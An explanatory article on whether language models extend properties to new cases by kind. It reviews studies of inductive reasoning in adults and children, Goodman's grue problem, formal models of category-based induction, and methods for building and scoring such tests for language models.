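# Do language models respect kinds when they extend properties to new cases?

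## What carrying a property over by kind means

Inductive reasoning means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. One common form is projection, which means extending a property from cases known to have it to cases not known to have it. Someone who learns that one robin has a certain bone expects the next robin to have it too, but learning that one robin is dusty creates no expectation about the next. Philosophers have long asked what justifies treating the two properties differently, and psychologists have measured how adults and children do it. More recently, researchers have begun giving similar tasks to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

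Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, asked 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. The explorer comes across a new bird called the shreeble, a man from the Barratos tribe and a sample of a very rare element, floridium. The shreeble is blue and nests in a eucalyptus tree, the man is obese and has brown skin, and the floridium burns with a green flame and conducts electricity. For each of the six properties, the students guessed what percentage of all shreebles, male Barratos or floridium samples on the island would share it, and wrote down why. One version of the questionnaire described a single specimen of each thing, and other versions described three or twenty, all with the property.

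After one sample, the students' most common estimate was 100% for floridium's conductivity and flame and for the Barratos' skin colour, and larger samples did not change those answers. Estimates for the shreebles and for obesity were lower after twenty specimens than the estimates for floridium and skin colour after one. The share of the tribe that students expected to be obese clearly rose with the number of obese men they heard about. Estimates for the blue shreebles showed a similar trend, but it was weak enough to be due to chance (p = .11).

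The students' reasons fit their estimates. Some wrote that things of that type are all alike in that respect, and others wrote that they vary. The table gives the number of students in each group and their average estimate, pooled over the three sample sizes. It leaves out the 7 to 19 students per question who gave another reason or only restated the sample.

| Property | Students citing uniformity | Their average estimate | Students citing variation | Their average estimate |
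|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |
| Floridium burns green | 31 | 97% | 6 | 82% |
| Barratos man is brown | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Shreeble nests in eucalyptus | 8 | 96% | 19 | 78% |
| Shreeble is blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
| Barratos man is obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |

Each student explained a guess just after making it, so the reasons could be afterthoughts. A second experiment by Nisbett and colleagues, with 115 students, makes that less likely. The students watched videotapes of a man making choices, such as between rock and classical music, and estimated how many of 100 participants from the same university had chosen as he did. Half had first listed the university's most common majors, ethnic backgrounds and religions, which drew their attention to how alike its students are. That half gave higher estimates, mostly when judging their own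 university. So people extend a property further across a group when they are led to see its members as more alike.

A category is any grouping of things under one description, such as shreebles, Barratos men or floridium. The members may have little else in common. Snowdrops and refrigerators both belong to the category "white things", but learning something new about a snowdrop tells you little about a refrigerator. A kind is a category whose members people take to share many properties for a common underlying reason, as with tigers or gold. Psychologists use the term psychological essentialism when people believe that the members share a hidden nature. A natural kind is a kind found in nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), such a grouping "reflects the structure of the natural world" and does not depend on human interests. An artifact is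 a kind of made object, such as a cup or a car. Some philosophers prefer a wider word than "natural" for all of these kinds. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, sides with Nelson Goodman, who used the word "relevant" to include musical works and types of machinery.

Many later experiments test whole categories instead of the specimens that Nisbett and colleagues asked about. In a typical item, which Heit (2000) uses as an example in *Properties of inductive reasoning*, people judge the strength of the argument "Goldfish thrive in sunlight, therefore tunas thrive in sunlight." Goldfish are the premise category, the one said to have the property, and tunas are the conclusion category, the one to which it may extend. Reasoning that relies on which categories the known and new cases belong to is called category-based induction. Experimenters often choose a blank property, which is unfamiliar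 or invented, such as "has the T9 hormone", so that nobody can answer from memory. The island study instead attached familiar properties to invented categories, which blocks recall just as well. The students knew only that a physicist had called floridium an element, so their answers about it depended mostly on the word "element".

### Why past cases are not enough

The island study bears on an old puzzle. Hume remarked that nobody expects all eggs to taste the same, though they look alike, and Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion when thousands are sometimes too few. Nisbett and colleagues answer that people bring beliefs about uniformity to the evidence. Heit connects these beliefs with Goodman's overhypotheses, such as the belief that samples of a metal either all conduct electricity or all fail to. But Goodman showed that a learner cannot get such beliefs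 from past cases alone.

Goodman begins with a contrast, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does. A man in this room who is a third son does nothing for the claim that all the men in the room are third sons. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so the form cannot be what makes one of them good. The "grue" problem sharpens this:

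1. Suppose that every emerald anyone examines before a certain time *t* is green.
2. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.
3. Every emerald examined before *t* is then grue as well as green. The same records fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.
4. Now someone digs up an emerald and examines it for the first time after *t*. If all emeralds are green, it is green. If all emeralds are grue, it is blue.

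The two generalizations differ only over emeralds that nobody has examined yet, and neither implies that any emerald changes colour. Anyone can make up endless other predicates that fit the past cases but differ elsewhere. A learner who goes only by fit with past cases therefore has no reason to expect unexamined emeralds to be green.

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition has to mention a time depends on the language one starts from, in reply to the objection that "grue" is rigged because its definition mentions one. Suppose a language's basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" applies to things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. In that language, "green" needs a time in its definition: a thing is green if it is examined before *t* and is grue, or if it is not and is bleen. Neither grammar nor meaning favors one pair of words over the other. Goodman's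 own solution was entrenchment, which depends on how often people have projected a predicate in the past. When two hypotheses have the same record of success, the one with the better-entrenched predicate wins, so "green" beats "grue", which people have never projected. This describes how people choose but leaves open whether they choose well, since, as Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the entrenchment of "green" might be a historical accident.

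In the essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine argued that predicates worth projecting pick out things of a kind, and that people are born with a sense of which things are alike. Green things seem similar to people, while grue things do not. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine calls this sense of similarity "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection", at least insofar as it fits regularities in nature well enough for simple predictions to succeed. People refine their groupings as they grow up, and science eventually replaces similarities in appearance with similarities based on theory, which is how whales came to be grouped with mammals.

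Quine's argument gives people some reason to trust their own sense of kinds, but it does not prove that this sense is the only workable one, and a machine need not share it. Buckner illustrates this with image-recognition networks. If engineers alter a photograph of a panda by amounts too small for a person to notice, such a network may label it a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence in one well-known case. In a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, networks trained only on doctored pictures classified ordinary new pictures well, so they must have learned not just noise but regularities that predict what a picture shows and that people cannot see. Buckner leaves open whether these regularities belong to the world or are by-products of the method. Either way, a person and a network can agree on nearly every ordinary photograph while sorting by different features, just as "green" and "grue" agree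 on every emerald examined before *t*.

### Four requirements

Agreement on familiar cases is therefore weak evidence that a learner respects kinds. Better evidence comes from cases where a learner who respects kinds would answer differently from one who doesn't. Four requirements pick out such cases.

When appearance and category membership conflict, a reasoner should extend a property according to membership. In an example from Heit, a blackbird looks more like a bat than like a flamingo, yet someone who learns that the blackbird has an unfamiliar organ should expect to find it in the flamingo before the bat. Appearance is still often the best available clue to membership, and Heit reports evidence that children and adults give it some weight even when they know the category.

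How far a learner extends a property should also depend on the property. Suppose a friend's new phone has an unusual charging socket and a cracked screen. Anybody thinking of buying the same model will expect the socket but not the crack, even though the category and the evidence, one phone, are the same for both. A learner who carried over everything, or nothing, would be wrong about one of the two. In the Barratos questions, too, the students met one man and extended his skin colour much further than his weight.

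Whether a property carries over to new cases depends on the sort of kind involved. If one lump of sulphur is yellow, the next will be too, but one cup's colour is no guide to the next cup's. Cups do share a function, so if one can hold coffee, the next probably can too. A learner therefore needs some grasp of what tends to be uniform among substances, among animals and among things people make for a purpose, rather than one fixed list of properties that carry over.

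Finally, the projection should allow for exceptions without being abandoned. Blackbirds are black, but females are brown and the occasional albino is white. A sensible person who learns that a particular blackbird is an albino stops expecting it to have black feathers, but still expects it to eat worms and other males to be black. The students in the imaginary-island study explained variation within a population in much the same way, mentioning differences between males and females, genetic mistakes and chance.

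None of the four requires the conclusion to be true. A person with mistaken ideas about chemistry may project properties in an orderly way and still be wrong about floridium.

### What a language model is

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations that depend on billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, so the first predictions are random too. During training, the network processes an enormous body of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half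 and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The procedure then shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. After trillions of tokens, the network continues most texts plausibly. Developers usually train it further on chosen examples and on feedback about its answers, which turns it into an assistant that answers questions.

This procedure does not explicitly involve kinds, so if a model projects by kind, it does so because that helped to predict text or because later training encouraged it. But the text comes from people, who have often written "green" and have written "grue" almost only in discussions of Goodman. A language model therefore trains on the record of past projections that Goodman thought determined which predicates can be projected, whereas an image network has to find its own groupings in pixels. This makes humanlike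 answers likely for familiar properties and cases, but it is unclear what happens with a new property or a case that nobody has written about.

To get the probability of a whole sentence, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". A tester can compare the probability of "sparrows are daxable" after the statement that robins are daxable with its probability after the statement that hammers are. The tester can also ask a question and look at the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, with the rest spread over other openings such as "It" or "Probably". The relative probability of Yes is its probability divided by the combined probability of Yes and No, which is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. This number measures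 how strongly the model leans towards Yes over No, not the percentage of sparrows it estimates are daxable, so it is not directly comparable with the percentages that the Michigan students wrote down.

### Why there is no single yes or no

A language model can meet one of the four requirements and fail another. It might correctly extend the blackbird's organ to the flamingo, then wrongly extend the cracked screen to every phone of the same model. "Language model" also covers thousands of systems, from small networks that only continue text to current assistants that reason at length before answering, so a failure in one is weak evidence about the others. Even within one system, the probability assigned to "Yes" may conflict with the written answer.

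People are the usual standard for judging whether a model extends a property correctly, but they are not always a good one. Nisbett and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which Quattrone and Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers the same videotapes of a man making a choice. Students at each university generalized more from his choice to his fellow students when they believed he came from the other university. The two groups cannot both be right about which student body is more uniform. A model that copied either group would score well for resembling people but would be no more accurate about the universities than that group was.

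## How people decide what carries over

Psychologists have several accounts of how people extend a property from one category to another. The accounts are mostly consistent on ordinary cases, such as people extending a property of robins more readily to sparrows than to penguins. They differ on what people do when a thing looks like one category but belongs to another, and on whether young children reason the way adults do.

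### Similarity and coverage

Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990), in *Category-based induction*, studied arguments such as "Grizzly bears love onions. Therefore, all bears love onions." They count an argument as strong if believing the premise leads people to believe the conclusion. Their similarity-coverage model computes this strength from two quantities. For one premise category P and one conclusion category C,

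strength = α × similarity(P, C) + (1 − α) × coverage(P, G)

G is the smallest category that includes both P and C, and coverage is the average similarity between P and the members of G. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from person to person.

G is birds, whether the pair is robins and sparrows or penguins and sparrows. The similarity scores below are invented. To keep the sums short, we assume that only five sorts of bird exist.

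| | Robin | Sparrow | Hawk | Duck | Penguin | Average (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to robin | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Similarity to penguin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.44 |

With α set to 0.5, the two arguments come out as follows:

- Robins to sparrows: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.77
- Penguins to sparrows: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.32

Coverage matters even when similarity is equal. The similarity between robins and penguins is the same in both directions, but the argument from robins to penguins scores 0.42 and the reverse only 0.32, because robins resemble more of the other birds.

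The model also reproduces a mistake people make. If the conclusion is about all birds, both terms reduce to coverage, so the argument from robins to all birds scores 0.64, well above the 0.42 for robins to penguins. Logically, the argument to all birds can't be stronger, since penguins must have any property that all birds have. In Osherson and colleagues' experiments, people tended to judge the argument from robins to all birds stronger than the one from robins to ostriches.

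When there are several premises, the model scores each member of G by its similarity to the closest premise category. Robins and penguins together have a coverage score of 0.80 for the five birds, so this varied pair supports a conclusion about all birds better than robins alone do. But adding that orangutans have the property too weakens the argument "Flies have it, therefore bees have it", because G grows from insects to animals, which flies and orangutans cover poorly. The model therefore needs a taxonomy as well as similarity scores.

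The similarity-coverage model makes no firm prediction about whether a blackbird that looks like a bat will share a property with a flamingo or with a bat, because the answer depends on α, the weight given to similarity rather than coverage. Suppose the flamingo's similarity to the blackbird is 0.4 and its coverage of birds is 0.5, while the bat's similarity to the blackbird is 0.6 and its coverage of animals is 0.2. At α = 0.5, the flamingo is the better source, with a score of 0.45 to the bat's 0.40, but at α = 0.8 the bat is better, with 0.52 to the flamingo's 0.42.

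Familiarity may be a simpler explanation for part of what the model explains by coverage. People know typical birds such as robins better than atypical ones such as penguins. The thesis *Reevaluating the determinants of category-based induction* separates familiarity from typicality by teaching people artificial categories and varying how often they see each item. It concludes that familiarity largely drives people's willingness to extend a property from an item to its whole category.

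### Shared features without a taxonomy

Steven Sloman proposed in 1993 that people don't need a stored taxonomy to extend properties. In his feature-based model, a new property becomes associated with the features of the premise category and then extends to anything that has enough of those features. If every feature is either present or absent, the strength of a one-premise argument is the share of the conclusion category's features that the premise category also has. Suppose the conclusion category is sparrows, and their features are feathers, a beak, eggs, flight, a small body, a habit of perching and a diet of seeds. Robins have six of these seven features, so an argument from robins to sparrows has a strength of 0.86. Penguins have three, so an argument from penguins has a strength of 0.43. The similarity-coverage model ranks the two arguments in the same order, but Sloman's calculation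 doesn't use the fact that all three are birds.

In *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree* (1998), Sloman tested property inheritance, which is projection from a category down to its members or subtypes. Anyone who accepts that robins and penguins are both birds should be equally sure that each has a property that all birds have. But participants judged the argument from birds to robins stronger than the argument from birds to penguins, as one would expect if they were comparing features, since robins are more like most people's idea of a bird. The difference largely disappeared when the argument stated that the smaller category belonged to the larger one. So people can follow the inheritance rule, but they often don't apply it unless the category membership is pointed out.

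The similarity-coverage and feature-based models, which Medin and colleagues (2003) describe as two of the most influential, don't take the property itself into account. But people guess at what a property might be even when it is blank. *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, the 2003 paper, proposes that people also look for whatever makes the premises relevant. For example, someone who hears that polar bears and penguins share an unfamiliar substance may suspect that it protects them from cold, and so doubt that camels have it.

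### A structure that fits the property

In *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning* (2009), Kemp and Tenenbaum treat projection as a guess about the complete set of things that have the property. Before any evidence, a person considers some sets more probable than others. These starting probabilities are the prior. Learning that robins have the property rules out every set without robins, and the rest follows from Bayes' rule:

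P(sparrows have it | robins have it) = prior of all sets with both robins and sparrows / prior of all sets with robins

As an invented example, suppose there are only three birds and the prior is 0.06 for robins alone, 0.12 for robins and sparrows, 0.02 for robins and penguins, and 0.10 for all three. The sets with robins add up to 0.30. Those that also include sparrows add up to 0.22, so the probability for sparrows is 0.22 / 0.30, or about 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.40 for penguins.

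Kemp and Tenenbaum derive the prior from a structure that connects the categories, and they use different structures for different properties:

- The taxonomic model has a tree, and categories close together on the tree tend to share properties.
- The spatial model places the categories on something like a map, where neighbours tend to share properties.
- The threshold model ranks them along one dimension, such as strength, and a property belongs to everything past a certain point.
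- The causal model has a network of causes, such as a food web, along which a property can pass.

Herring and seals are far apart on a tree of species, so an enzyme found in herring is unlikely to be in seals. But for a parasite, the food web matters more. Seals can catch it by eating herring, while herring are less likely to catch it from seals. Neither similarity nor feature overlap explains why people would draw such different conclusions about the same two animals.

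Tenenbaum, Kemp and Shafto present this approach as a way to make people's intuitive theories about nature precise enough to calculate with. A researcher who chose the structure after seeing the answers could fit many patterns, so the model is informative only if the researcher chooses the structure first. The model also doesn't explain how a child learns which structure suits which property.

### Belief in a hidden nature

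Essentialists about tigers think that a hidden nature causes tigers' stripes, and that a tiger without stripes would still have that nature. Medin and Ortony (1989) added that people need not know what this nature is, because their concept of a tiger contains a placeholder for it. As Rakoczy and Cacchione write in *Essentialism*, laypeople who have to say what makes something a tiger tend to defer to zoologists or to future research. They also regard tigers as a grouping that exists in nature, unlike Tuesdays, and overestimate how alike the members of such a kind are.

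Susan Gelman, a developmental psychologist, calls essentialism a cognitive bias. In her 2025 review *Childhood Essentialism*, she points out that it misleads people even about animals, since no inner property is identical in all members of a species. But it also encourages people to look past misleading appearances. She quotes a child who said of snakes, "Inside they're the same."

Nobody can observe a placeholder, so researchers infer the belief from how people reason. Some ask people whether an animal is still the same kind of animal after its appearance changes. Essentialism also implies that people will extend hidden properties to members of a kind that look different, even if they can't say why the members should be alike, but won't extend accidental properties such as mud on the feet.

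### What four-year-olds do

The blackbird that looks like a bat comes from an experiment by Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*. They first gave 20 Stanford undergraduates 20 sets of three pictures. In one set, the students read in captions that the flamingo's heart had only a right aortic arch and the bat's only a left one, and had to decide which the blackbird had. Across the sets, they chose by category 86% of the time, which for the blackbird meant the flamingo's right arch. Eighteen other students had rated how alike the pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 7. Pairs meant to look alike averaged 5.49, and pairs from the same category averaged 2.46.

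At the time, many psychologists thought that young children relied on appearances. In one earlier study, a typical four-year-old grouped a fire engine with an apple because both were red. Gelman and Markman therefore tested 59 four-year-old preschoolers in northern California with simpler facts. An experimenter called a tropical fish a "fish", a dolphin a "dolphin" and a shark a "fish", and had the child repeat the names. The child heard that the tropical fish breathes underwater and the dolphin comes up to breathe, and then had to decide how the shark breathes. Other sets included squirrels, dinosaurs, gold and pearls.

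The study used two control groups to check for other explanations. One group saw the same pictures, but the experimenter called the shark a "dolphin", so that the name and appearance pointed to the same answer. The other group saw only the shark and heard no facts about the other animals. Later experiments changed the names, the task or the properties. Guessing would give 50% in every row of the table.

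| Test | Children | Choices by category |
|---|---|---|
| Name and appearance conflict | 19 | 68% |
| Name and appearance agree | 20 | 88% |
| No facts about the other two pictures | 20 | 53% |
| Conflict again, with a reminder that both answers were good | 18 | 73% |
| Conflict, new pictures, same name | 16 | 68% |
| Conflict, new pictures, synonym or broader name | 16 | 63% |
| Choosing a coloured dot for the third picture | 16 | 57% |
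| Properties that depend on size, shape or texture | 20 | 49% |

Children without the extra facts were close to guessing, so the children in the first row did not know the answers beforehand. Seven of the 19 chose by category on at least 15 of the 20 sets, and none chose by appearance that often. But appearance still affected the children, who did much better when it agreed with the name.

The last three rows concern what the children understood. In the synonym test, one rabbit was called a "rabbit" and the other a "bunny", so the children could not match words. They still chose by category more often than chance. In the dot test, the experimenter put a red dot on one rabbit and a yellow dot on a squirrel, and the child picked a dot for a second rabbit. Here the category was irrelevant, and the children's choices did not differ reliably from chance. However, the gap between the two tests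 is small (63% and 57%), and with synonyms only 6% of children chose by category on at least seven of the eight sets, compared with 31% when the names matched.

The final experiment used properties such as weight. A child heard that the tropical fish weighed 20 pounds and the dolphin 100, and had to choose a weight for the shark. The average was 49%, but four of the 20 children consistently went by appearance, four consistently and wrongly went by category, and twelve had no clear preference. So some four-year-olds distinguish properties that depend on the kind from those that depend on size or shape, but others use category for both.

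Gelman and Markman tested only natural kinds, so, as they acknowledge, their results can't show whether the children treated natural kinds differently from other named categories. They suggest that children may begin by assuming that every named category works like a natural kind, and learn the exceptions later.

### A shared name as one more feature

Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher gave a different explanation in 2004. In their view, a young child hears "fish" as one more feature of the shark, like its grey colour, rather than as a sign that the shark belongs to a kind. Kloos, Fisher and Sloutsky summarize the evidence in *Dissociation between Categorization and Induction Early in Development* (2005). Young children, but not adults, judge two things to look more alike if they have the same name, and sounds can interfere with young children's processing of pictures. The influence of names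 declines with age.

The model that Sloutsky and Fisher built on this idea, SINC (for Similarity-Induction-Categorization), can be illustrated with invented numbers:

1. The similarity of two things starts at 1, and each visible feature on which they differ multiplies it by 0.7. A difference in name multiplies it by 0.2, because names attract more attention.
2. The shark and the tropical fish differ on four of six visible features but have the same name. Their similarity is 0.7⁴, or 0.24.
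3. The shark and the dolphin differ on one visible feature and in name. Their similarity is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14.
4. The child chooses each animal in proportion to its similarity. The tropical fish gets 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63% of the choices.

This result is close to what Gelman and Markman observed, but the calculation includes no beliefs about fish. If a different name reduced similarity less, multiplying it by 0.5, the figure would fall to 41%, and most choices would follow appearance.

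The synonyms are a problem for this explanation because "rabbit" and "bunny" sound nothing alike. Supporters of the similarity account reply that children often hear such words together, as in "bunny rabbit". *The influence of label co-occurrence and semantic similarity on children's inductive generalization* (2015) reports that preschoolers extend properties more readily between things with names like these than between things whose names are related but rarely occur together, such as "lamb" and "sheep".

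The same ambiguity is stronger for a language model, because it encounters most categories through their names. If it extends a property from one "fish" to another, the repeated word alone may explain the answer.

### The invented animals

Sloutsky, Kloos and Fisher invented two kinds of bug-like creature to test whether children extend properties by kind when the creatures aren't named. In the early version that Kloos and colleagues describe, 16 children aged four and five learned that "ziblets" have more fingers than buttons, while "flurps" have fewer. The rest of a creature's appearance did not indicate its kind. After practice with feedback, the children sorted new creatures with 95% accuracy. They then saw three creatures without names and heard, for instance, that the top one had thick blood. One of the other two was the same kind as the top one, and the other looked more like it. The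 children chose the one of the same kind as sharing the property only 27% of the time. They still remembered the rule afterwards, when they sorted the creatures from these trials with 82% accuracy.

In the published study, *When Looks Are Everything* (2007), Sloutsky, Kloos and Fisher also concluded that children who had learned the categories ignored them when extending a property to new cases. Gelman and Sandra Waxman objected that ziblets and flurps were arbitrary groupings rather than natural kinds, arguing that no real kind is defined by a single ratio. In their reply, *What's beyond looks?* (2007), Sloutsky and colleagues cite a study that distinguishes two species of mouse partly by the ratio of tail stripes to tail circumference. They add that the children also heard about the creatures' behaviour, blood and way of catching food. More broadly, they complain that Gelman and Waxman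 had not specified how much a child must learn about a new animal before treating it as a kind.

Gelman and Natalie Davidson specified the categories more fully in 2013. They made ziblets animals and flurps machines, told children where each came from and what it lived on, and replaced the ratio with markings on the antennae that stood for eyes or bolts. Four- and five-year-olds now chose by category 78% of the time. But the new markings were also much easier to notice, so Sloutsky, Deng and colleagues tested the two changes separately in *Conceptual influences on induction* (2015). In one experiment, 24 children got the noticeable markings, now described as round or sharp teeth, without the background information. In another, 24 children got the full story about animals and machines but had to use the ratio. The table gives the share of choices that followed the category in these experiments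 and in Gelman and Davidson's.

| | Rule hard to notice | Rule easy to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Little information about the kinds | 27.5% (Gelman and Davidson) | 66% (Sloutsky and colleagues) |
| Rich information about the kinds | 27% (Sloutsky and colleagues) | 78% (Gelman and Davidson) |

Making the rule easy to notice had a large effect on the children. Information about kinds had almost no effect on them unless the rule was also easy to notice. Adults followed the category in both new experiments, 85% of the time with the noticeable markings and 93% with the story and the ratio.

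The results in the bottom row are hard for Gelman's side to explain. Children who knew that ziblets eat grapes and flurps run on electricity still chose by appearance if the rule was hard to notice. The counting wasn't too difficult, because Sloutsky and colleagues taught 15 other children that creatures with more fingers than buttons have the same stuff inside, and these children chose correctly on 92% of new sets. But that lesson told the children which feature mattered for the insides, so their success is little evidence of what they would infer from membership alone.

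The right-hand column does not prove that children reason by similarity either. A child who picks the creature with the same teeth may be matching a visible feature or using the teeth to identify the kind, and both lead to the same answer. The difference between 66% and 78% might reflect the richer information, but the two numbers come from different laboratories. *Ontological Constraints in Children's Inductive Inferences* (2018) describes the general problem that researchers need both tight control over appearance and categories that children find meaningful. It is difficult to control the appearance of real animals and to make invented ones meaningful to children.

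### Where the dispute stands

*When Development and Learning Decrease Memory* reports that after using pictures to extend a property to new cases, five-year-olds remember the pictures more accurately than adults do. That fits the idea that children compare the pictures in detail while adults note only the category, but children would also remember more if they simply looked for longer. Godwin and Fisher (2015), in *Inductive generalization with familiar categories*, tested children aged three to five on animals they knew well. Contrary to what essentialism suggests, the youngest did not ignore a misleading resemblance. But no age group preferred it to category membership, contrary to what the similarity account suggests.

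The two sides also disagree about when children begin to reason by category. Sloutsky and colleagues think this ability develops slowly, with seven-year-olds in transition, and cite a 2012 study by Badger and Shapiro in which most children made the change by about seven. Gelman's 2025 review still lists the flamingo and bat task among the tests that children pass by four or five. But Gelman also notes that young children reason well about a category when a trusted adult names it, and often go by shape when they classify things themselves. This could explain why children did well with sharks and badly with unnamed ziblets, though those in the ziblet studies had just classified the creatures accurately.

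Theories of adult reasoning have moved towards combining the two approaches. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2025), in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, review a long debate between accounts that use explicit rules and accounts that compare new cases with old ones, and favour Bayesian models that do both. Such models can describe a person who uses similarity for one problem and membership for another, but they don't settle the dispute over which comes first in childhood. Both sides agree that names affect children's answers and that adults usually rely more on membership than on appearance when judging hidden biological properties.

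The table applies each account to the blackbird, when the property is an unfamiliar feature of the heart.

| Account | Which animal the blackbird should match | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity-coverage | The flamingo or the bat, depending on α | More or less weight on direct similarity |
| Feature-based | Whichever shares more of the blackbird's features, including any hidden ones the person knows | Attention to different features |
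| Structured Bayesian | The flamingo, if the person uses a tree of species | A property that suits another structure, such as an infection |
| Essentialism | The flamingo, for children as well as adults | A property that does not depend on the animal's nature, such as its weight |
| Similarity first, categories later | The bat for young children, the flamingo for adults | For young children, a shared name or another noticeable feature |

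## How to build a test for a language model

In the flamingo and bat task, a child sees three pictures, repeats the names and picks an answer. A text-only model must receive all of this in words, and a tester who writes "this bird" has already told it which category the animal belongs to. Each choice in turning a children's task into text affects what a right or wrong answer shows.

### Categories and properties

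The tester can use real or invented categories. Real ones such as robins don't have to be described, because the model has learned much of what people write about them. But the tester can't control the training data, which may include the answer. With invented categories, the tester has to supply all the information. If there is too little of it, critics can object that the grouping isn't a kind at all, as they did with the ziblets.

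Invented categories also make it easy to write a question that nobody could answer. For example, "If wugs are daxable, are toves daxable?" has no right answer, because nothing connects wugs to toves. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, point out that a model may fail because its training data don't support the generalization. They call a training set fair only if a simple baseline learner could learn the task perfectly from it. In one example, the task is to work out whether short logical sentences such as "if true, then not true" are true. Four of the eight sentences are enough for training, because they show "if" with every pair of truth values and "not" with both true and false. A learner that had never seen "not" applied to "false" could only guess the result.

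We can rarely be certain that a property extends to a new case, so a test shouldn't require the right answer to be certain. It should only require that an ideal learner with the same information as the model could beat chance. Otherwise, failing the test shows nothing about the model.

This rule exposes a limitation of blank properties. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) uses "are daxable" and "have feps". Even an ideal learner couldn't tell whether being daxable is more like having a certain bone or more like being dusty. A test with only blank properties therefore can't show whether a model treats different types of property differently. One compromise is a property whose type is clear but whose details are new, such as "was born with a jaw bone called the dorvic". Nobody has written about which animals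 have a dorvic, but it is clearly part of an animal's anatomy.

### Scoring the answer

Rodriguez and colleagues state that one category has the property, ask whether another has it too, and request a Yes or No. They score the answer by the relative probability of Yes. Models have separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and the same words after a space, so the tester has to combine them. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, add up the spellings:

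relative probability of Yes = P(any spelling of Yes) / [P(any spelling of Yes) + P(any spelling of No)]

Rodriguez and colleagues instead use the more probable spelling of each word and count a score above 0.5 as a Yes. This cut-off can hide a correct ranking. Suppose a model that tends to agree with everything scores 0.9 for extending a property from robins to sparrows and 0.7 for extending it from hammers to sparrows. It gets the second question wrong, but it still ranks robins as the better evidence. So the tester should compare scores between items as well as count correct answers.

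A second method doesn't require an answer, only the probability of the same conclusion after different premises:

score = log P(sparrows are daxable | robins are daxable) − log P(sparrows are daxable | hammers are daxable)

Both terms use the same conclusion, so the effects of its length and the rarity of its words largely cancel out. If the two values were −9.2 and −11.5 in natural logarithms, the difference would be 2.3, making the conclusion about ten times as probable after the premise about robins. Some of this difference may come from the topic, since a text about robins is more likely to mention sparrows, whatever it says about them. The tester can remove this effect by scoring only the words after "sparrows".

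Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding ways of testing produced lower scores, especially for models with fewer parameters and less training data. For example, a tester can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Models often do better on the comparison, because answering the question also requires the skill of judging sentences. It is less clear that comparing probabilities is better for testing projection, because a conclusion can become more probable merely by repeating words from the premise.

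The third option is to let the model answer freely. This suits current assistants, which often reason at length before they answer. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) note that a model may fail a problem when it has little room to reason and solve the same problem when it has more. However, each run produces one answer instead of a probability. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments that psychologists had run on people. They repeated every trial ten times and counted how often a model chose each option. The answers varied little between runs, so they also asked the models to state a distribution over the options.

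### Ruling out easier explanations

Because hammers are so unlike birds, a model can correctly answer that they don't share a property of birds even if it has no concept of a bird. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore test each broad category with equal numbers of members and non-members, where half the non-members are the most similar to the category and half are the least similar.

A test can measure similarity in two ways. One is based on which of three things people pick as the odd one out. It gives bees a similarity to birds of 0.92 and penguins 0.82, so a model that used only these scores would extend a property of birds to bees before penguins. The other is based on how words occur in text. It gives headlights a similarity to vehicles of 0.82 and hot-air balloons 0.59. Since a model could rely on either kind of similarity, a test that controls for only one may fail to detect reliance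 on the other.

Some questions should pair a premise about one property with a conclusion about another. If birds are daxable, that is no reason to think that robins have feps. A model that still answers Yes is responding to the two categories and ignoring the property. When the premise and conclusion share a property, the tester can also replace "are daxable" with "have feps" in both sentences, which should not change the answers.

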